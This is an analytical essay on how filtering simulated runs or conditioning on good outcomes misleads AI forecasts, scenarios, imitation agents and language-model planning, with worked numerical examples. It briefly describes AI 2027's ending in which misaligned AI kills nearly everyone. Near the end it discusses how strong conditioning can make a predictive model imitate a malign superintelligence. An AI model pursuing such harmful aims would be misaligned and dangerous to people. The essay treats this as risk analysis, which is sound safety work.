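Among runs that reached a slightly stricter coding milestone in 2027, the share with b below 0.7 rose from 17% to 35%. This is partly because some inputs make AI more useful to researchers both before and after it automates coding. The program also samples the inputs for coding and research taste jointly, so fast progress in one usually comes with fast progress in the other. These shared influences are confounders inside the simulation. A forecaster who sees coding automated early should expect a faster take-off, but a company that reached the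 milestone sooner by hiring more engineers would not double the chance of such rapid acceleration by doing so.

The model's predecessor relied even more on this kind of condition. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. They reasoned that most barriers that could block a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have blocked the superhuman coder. This is correct conditioning, since the early date is evidence that those barriers don't exist. It would be a mistake to use the same one-year estimate for a future in which a government had delayed the coder or a crash programme had produced it despite the barriers. The forecast also held training compute fixed, which is an intervention on an input, so its table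 combines conditioning and intervening.

Published median dates can also mislead about the length of take-off. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that the median dates for the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI are about three years apart, but the median time between the milestones is only about 1.25 years. The date of the first milestone and the wait for the second both have a long tail of late outcomes, so their medians don't add up to the median date of the second. A planner who wants the length of take-off therefore has to measure it in each run before deciding whether to filter the runs or change their inputs.

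### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a much smaller model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa. It has eight parameters, while Kwa counts 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model is that it is sensitive to the time horizon. Changing only whether time-horizon doublings speed up could move its forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

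The smaller model has two equations. S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

rate of change of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

In the first equation, automating tasks lets people concentrate on the rest. When AI can do half the tasks, human labour counts double, and when it can do 99%, human labour counts a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β again makes further improvements harder. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises.

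Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute at the low end and a 240-million-fold increase at the high end. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032, and v and β had the largest effects on that date in Kwa's sensitivity analysis. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

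That analysis fixes one input at a time and draws the others at random. Kwa draws the basic inputs independently, so v behaves like a variable without parents in a causal Bayesian network, and selecting runs with a particular value of v gives the same answer as setting v to that value. The two methods can give different answers for inputs that the AI Futures Model draws together, because selecting runs with fast coding progress also selects runs with fast progress in research taste, while setting the coding input alone does not.

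Filtering METR's runs by their results can be misleading even though the inputs are independent. Kwa reports that computing power per coder, counting human and AI coders together, is much lower than today in runs that automate research around 2030, but about the same as today in runs that do so around 2035. This happens because fast automation adds so many AI coders that each has less computing power. Someone sorting the runs by date might wrongly conclude that giving each coder more computing power slows research down, when in the equations more computing power speeds it up.

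METR's model also has no separate phase for superhuman research taste, so Kwa offers it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of the take-off that follows. Because computing power is an input, planners can use the model to estimate how a cut in computing power would change the date of 99% automation. To estimate how the cut would affect the later stages of take-off, they need the larger model or another one like it.

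### An invented example: early and late coding

Suppose that AI research is either easy or hard, with equal probability. Automated coding comes early in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Take-off then lasts one year if research is easy and five if it is hard, whenever coding was automated. A thousand runs would look like this:

| Runs | Number | Average take-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
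| Easy research, early coding | 400 | 1 year |
| Easy research, late coding | 100 | 1 year |
| Hard research, early coding | 100 | 5 years |
| Hard research, late coding | 400 | 5 years |
| **All with early coding** | 500 | 1.8 years |
| **All with late coding** | 500 | 4.2 years |

A government worried about a sudden take-off might look at the bottom two rows and decide to delay automated coding, expecting to gain 2.4 years. But if a policy makes coding late in every run and changes nothing else, half of the runs still have easy research:

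average take-off | do(late coding) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0 years

The average was also 3.0 years without the policy. The policy delays 500 runs, which moves them into the "late" group, but their take-offs still average 1.8 years. This lowers the group's average from 4.2 to 3.0 years.

The filtered figures are useful to an observer who does not intervene. If the early period passes without automated coding or any intervention, the chance that research is hard rises from 50% to 80%, and 4.2 years is the right forecast. Under a policy that guarantees a late date, the same observation gives no information about research. A successful delay therefore removes a possible warning of a fast take-off, and officials who forget this could become too confident that take-off will be slow.

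Forecasters sometimes filter more gradually by giving some runs more weight than others. In the later 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thought the model was too confident that coding would be automated soon. He lowered the probability of automation by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, then reweighted all the runs to match his own distribution of dates. In the invented example, reweighting the runs so that those that automate coding early count for 40% of the total instead of 50% would lengthen the expected take-off from 3.0 to 3.24 years.

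Whether that adjustment is right depends on why the forecaster expects a later date. If they think research may be harder than the model assumes, take-off should be slower too. If they think a government may intervene, reweighting wrongly treats the delay as evidence that research is hard. Halstead's reasons were mostly doubts about the model and concerns about research bottlenecks, so the method is reasonable here, although each reason might affect take-off differently.

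The AI Futures Project now also states its forecasts as conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. But its model has no government that might react to events, so leaving out a slowdown works like an intervention rather than conditioning. Real futures without a slowdown might differ from the modeled ones, because governments are less likely to slow AI progress if it hasn't alarmed them. Conditioning on their inaction would then make fast progress less likely than it is in the model.

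### What a real delay would also change

No real policy would delay automated coding without changing anything else. Companies might keep buying chips during the delay and have far more computing power when take-off began. Suppose this shortened take-off by a third in the 500 delayed runs of the example. Their average would fall from 1.8 years to 1.2, so the delay would make take-off faster, although the filtered runs suggested it would make take-off much slower.

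The AI Futures Model gives some support to the opposite effect. A user of the December version found that changing one input, which governs whether time-horizon doublings get easier, lengthened the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4. A follow-up test changed different combinations of inputs to move automated coding to around 2040, and take-off lasted about four years and two months each time, probably because companies add computing power and staff more slowly by then. If so, the later date itself slows take-off in the model, in addition to the association that comes from shared inputs.

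METR's assumptions about computing power, which roughly follow the AI Futures Model's after 2030, show why one might expect a late take-off to be either faster or slower than an early one. Computing power doubles in 2030, but its yearly growth then declines steadily towards 25% in 2058. Companies would therefore have roughly 500 times as much computing power in 2040 as in 2030, but it would be growing about 1.7-fold a year instead of doubling. Kokotajlo has suggested that the accumulated stock might make a late take-off extremely fast, particularly if the first methods to automate research waste computing power, leaving a lot of room for improvement. The simulation's result depends on how it represents the effects of the larger stock and the slower growth, and there is no past take-off to check it against.

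The method of delay also matters, because a limit on chips would stop the stock from building up, while a ban on using AI agents for coding would not. The later version of the AI Futures Model explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs, which lets its builders estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power for AI development. It also accounts for the time companies need to retrain a model before they can benefit from new software, which makes take-off somewhat slower. For a planner considering a limit on chips, rerunning this version with less computing power is much better than picking out the old runs in which coding came late.

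### Scenarios written from a good ending

Writers can also shape a story by conditioning on its outcome. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. It has two endings. In the one the project thought more likely, companies keep racing and misaligned AI systems kill nearly everybody. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and keeps control.

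Lifland says in the AXRP interview that the writers added the second ending partly to ask, "if we condition on success, what does that look like?" He agrees that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should. The writers tried to find a version that would still end well if a few months were not enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't write one that seemed realistic. The good ending therefore illustrates how success might look, but it is a poor guide to whether a slowdown of a few months would be enough.

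The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Before *AI 2040* came out, AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Lifland, who agreed, that *AI 2027*'s good ending forecasts what governments do and is partly wishful about alignment, while the new scenario would be wishful about governments and would forecast progress on alignment.

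This is better for planning because governments can choose a policy, so a writer can impose that choice and ask what follows. A writer who assumes that alignment turns out to be easy is selecting a convenient world, since nobody can choose how hard alignment is, and the resulting plan may fail in other worlds. Imposing a policy still doesn't explain how to get governments to adopt it, which may be the hardest part of *AI 2040*.

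### Agents that copy luck

AI researchers ran into the problem with backward planning when they trained agents to imitate past successes. Agents such as Decision Transformer learn from records of earlier attempts at a task to predict what the player did next, given the situation and the final score. The user then specifies a high score, and the agent takes the action it predicts.

Suppose 1,000 people each chose between a sure payment of 3 and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 and otherwise nothing. Half of them gambled, and 50 of those won. An agent trained on these records will always gamble when asked for 10, because everyone who ended with 10 had gambled, and it will receive 1 on average. When asked for 3, it will take the sure payment. Training on a million more records would not change these results.

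Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with a similar game. One option always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that asks for 1 and copies the players who got it takes the losing gamble a third of the time. They compared Decision Transformer with their own method, ESPER, on this game and two harder ones, scoring each so that the best possible average was 1:

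| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Most earlier tests had used games with little or no randomness. If an action always has the same result, repeating what a past winner did will work again, so those tests did not reveal the weakness.

Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect learner, an agent using this approach can consistently reach a goal if and only if knowing that a past player reached it reveals nothing extra about how chance events turned out. The goal of ending with 10 fails this test because reaching it reveals that the gamble paid off, while the goal of choosing the sure payment passes.

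ESPER sorts past attempts into groups, using a second network to check that the group labels don't help predict chance events. It then replaces each attempt's score with the average for its group. In the example, every gambler gets a score of 1, including the 50 winners, and everyone who took the sure payment gets 3. An agent conditioned on the best available score now takes the sure payment. ESPER needs records of failures as well as successes, so a collection of success stories isn't enough.

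Copying winners can still be better than copying everybody. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a plan succeeds, and people chose their plans without any special knowledge. If a share p of people chose a plan with success rate s, then choosing plans in the proportions found among the winners succeeds with probability

Σ p × s² / Σ p × s

Copying winners succeeds at least as often as the average for everybody, Σ p × s, where p is the share of people who choose a plan and s is that plan's success rate. With two equally popular plans that succeed 60% and 30% of the time, copying winners succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 45% for copying people at random and 60% for always using the better plan. But most winners may have used the worse plan if it is much more popular. If nine people in ten choose the 30% plan, it will account for 82% of the successes.

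### Taking one's own choice as evidence

The advantage of copying winners can disappear if the winners knew something that the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one, so in a record of the expert's choices, P(prize | box 1 opened) and P(prize | box 2 opened) are both 100%.

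Now let an AI agent act by sampling from a model of this record, without knowing where the prize is. It opens either box with probability 50%. If it then conditions on its own choice as if the expert had made it, it concludes that the prize must be in the box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a "self-delusion". The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which gives no evidence about the boxes:

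P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%

The agent can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2. Ordinary conditioning can't handle this case because the expert never opens the wrong box, so the model gives this event zero probability. Ortega and colleagues' rule is to condition on observations and treat all of the agent's past actions as interventions. Under fairly broad conditions, an agent that follows this rule will eventually act like the expert.

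The problem disappears if the agent can see everything that guided the expert, just as conditioning and intervening agree for a lab that knows it is hazardous. Detailed observations sometimes come close to this. But Ortega and colleagues show that planning backwards from a goal can cause the same error when some knowledge remains hidden. Choosing a goal is an action by the agent. Wanting the prize gives no information about which box it is in, yet conditioning on reaching the goal changes the agent's beliefs about such hidden facts.

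ESPER wouldn't solve this by itself. Its proof assumes the agent sees everything the past players saw. If those players gambled only after receiving a reliable tip, their average winnings would be high, but an agent without the tip would still do badly by copying them.

### Asking a language model how things went well

A planner can make both mistakes with a single prompt, by telling a language model that it is 2045 and advanced AI has turned out well, then asking it to write the history of how this happened. If the model predicts the text well, the history will be typical of good futures and will reflect their luck and whatever the people in them knew.

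Suppose alignment is easy in half of 1,000 possible futures and hard in the rest. Companies run tests that usually reveal which it is, then slow down either briefly or for a long time:

| Futures | Number | Good endings | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy alignment, brief slowdown | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Easy alignment, long slowdown | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Hard alignment, brief slowdown | 100 | 5 | 5% |
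| Hard alignment, long slowdown | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Of the 615 good endings, 410 follow a brief slowdown, so two-thirds of accurate histories of those endings would describe one. But a government that imposed a brief slowdown everywhere would succeed only 47.5% of the time, compared with 65% for a long one. If it chose between them in the proportions found in those histories, it would succeed 53% of the time, which is worse than always imposing a long slowdown and worse than the 61.5% that companies achieve by following their tests.

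A planner who knew that alignment was hard could say so in the prompt. In the futures where alignment is hard, 160 of the 165 good endings follow a long slowdown, so the histories would point to the better policy. Without such information, a model might pick a plausible-seeming technical solution at random and describe how well it worked, just as the agent with the boxes became certain of its own guess. A confident and detailed history is therefore not evidence that the solution would work.

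*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses using predictive models to produce plans for reducing AI risk. It adds that this use has its own danger, because asking for a better result means conditioning on something less likely, which makes the model more likely to predict something unsafe. For example, an exceptionally good plan might be more typical of a superintelligent AI than of a human author, and that AI might have harmful aims.

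Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that such an AI wrote the text, and that the AI would meet any standard the planner sets. If one human plan in ten would meet the standard, the probability that the AI is the author rises to about 9%. If the planner raises the standard so that only one human plan in a thousand would meet it, the probability rises to about 91%. Asking for a modest plan may therefore be safer and more useful than asking for a brilliant one.

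*Conditioning Predictive Models* nevertheless holds that conditioning on something good can work much better than just hoping for it, provided the model considers it unlikely that a malign superintelligence already exists. This seems plausible when a plan's success depends mainly on the plan itself, because copying plans from the successful futures then works better than copying plans from all of them. It is harder to accept when success depends on hidden facts about alignment, as in the example of the two slowdowns.

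Simulated futures that end well can still suggest plans. A planner can put a promising one into a new prompt, leave the ending open, and ask how often the plan would succeed. The prompt should say that the planner chose the plan without knowing whether alignment is easy. Otherwise the model may treat a brief slowdown as evidence that the tests were reassuring. It would then forecast a 75% chance of success, which is the rate for companies that chose a brief slowdown because their tests were reassuring, when the planner should expect 47.5%.
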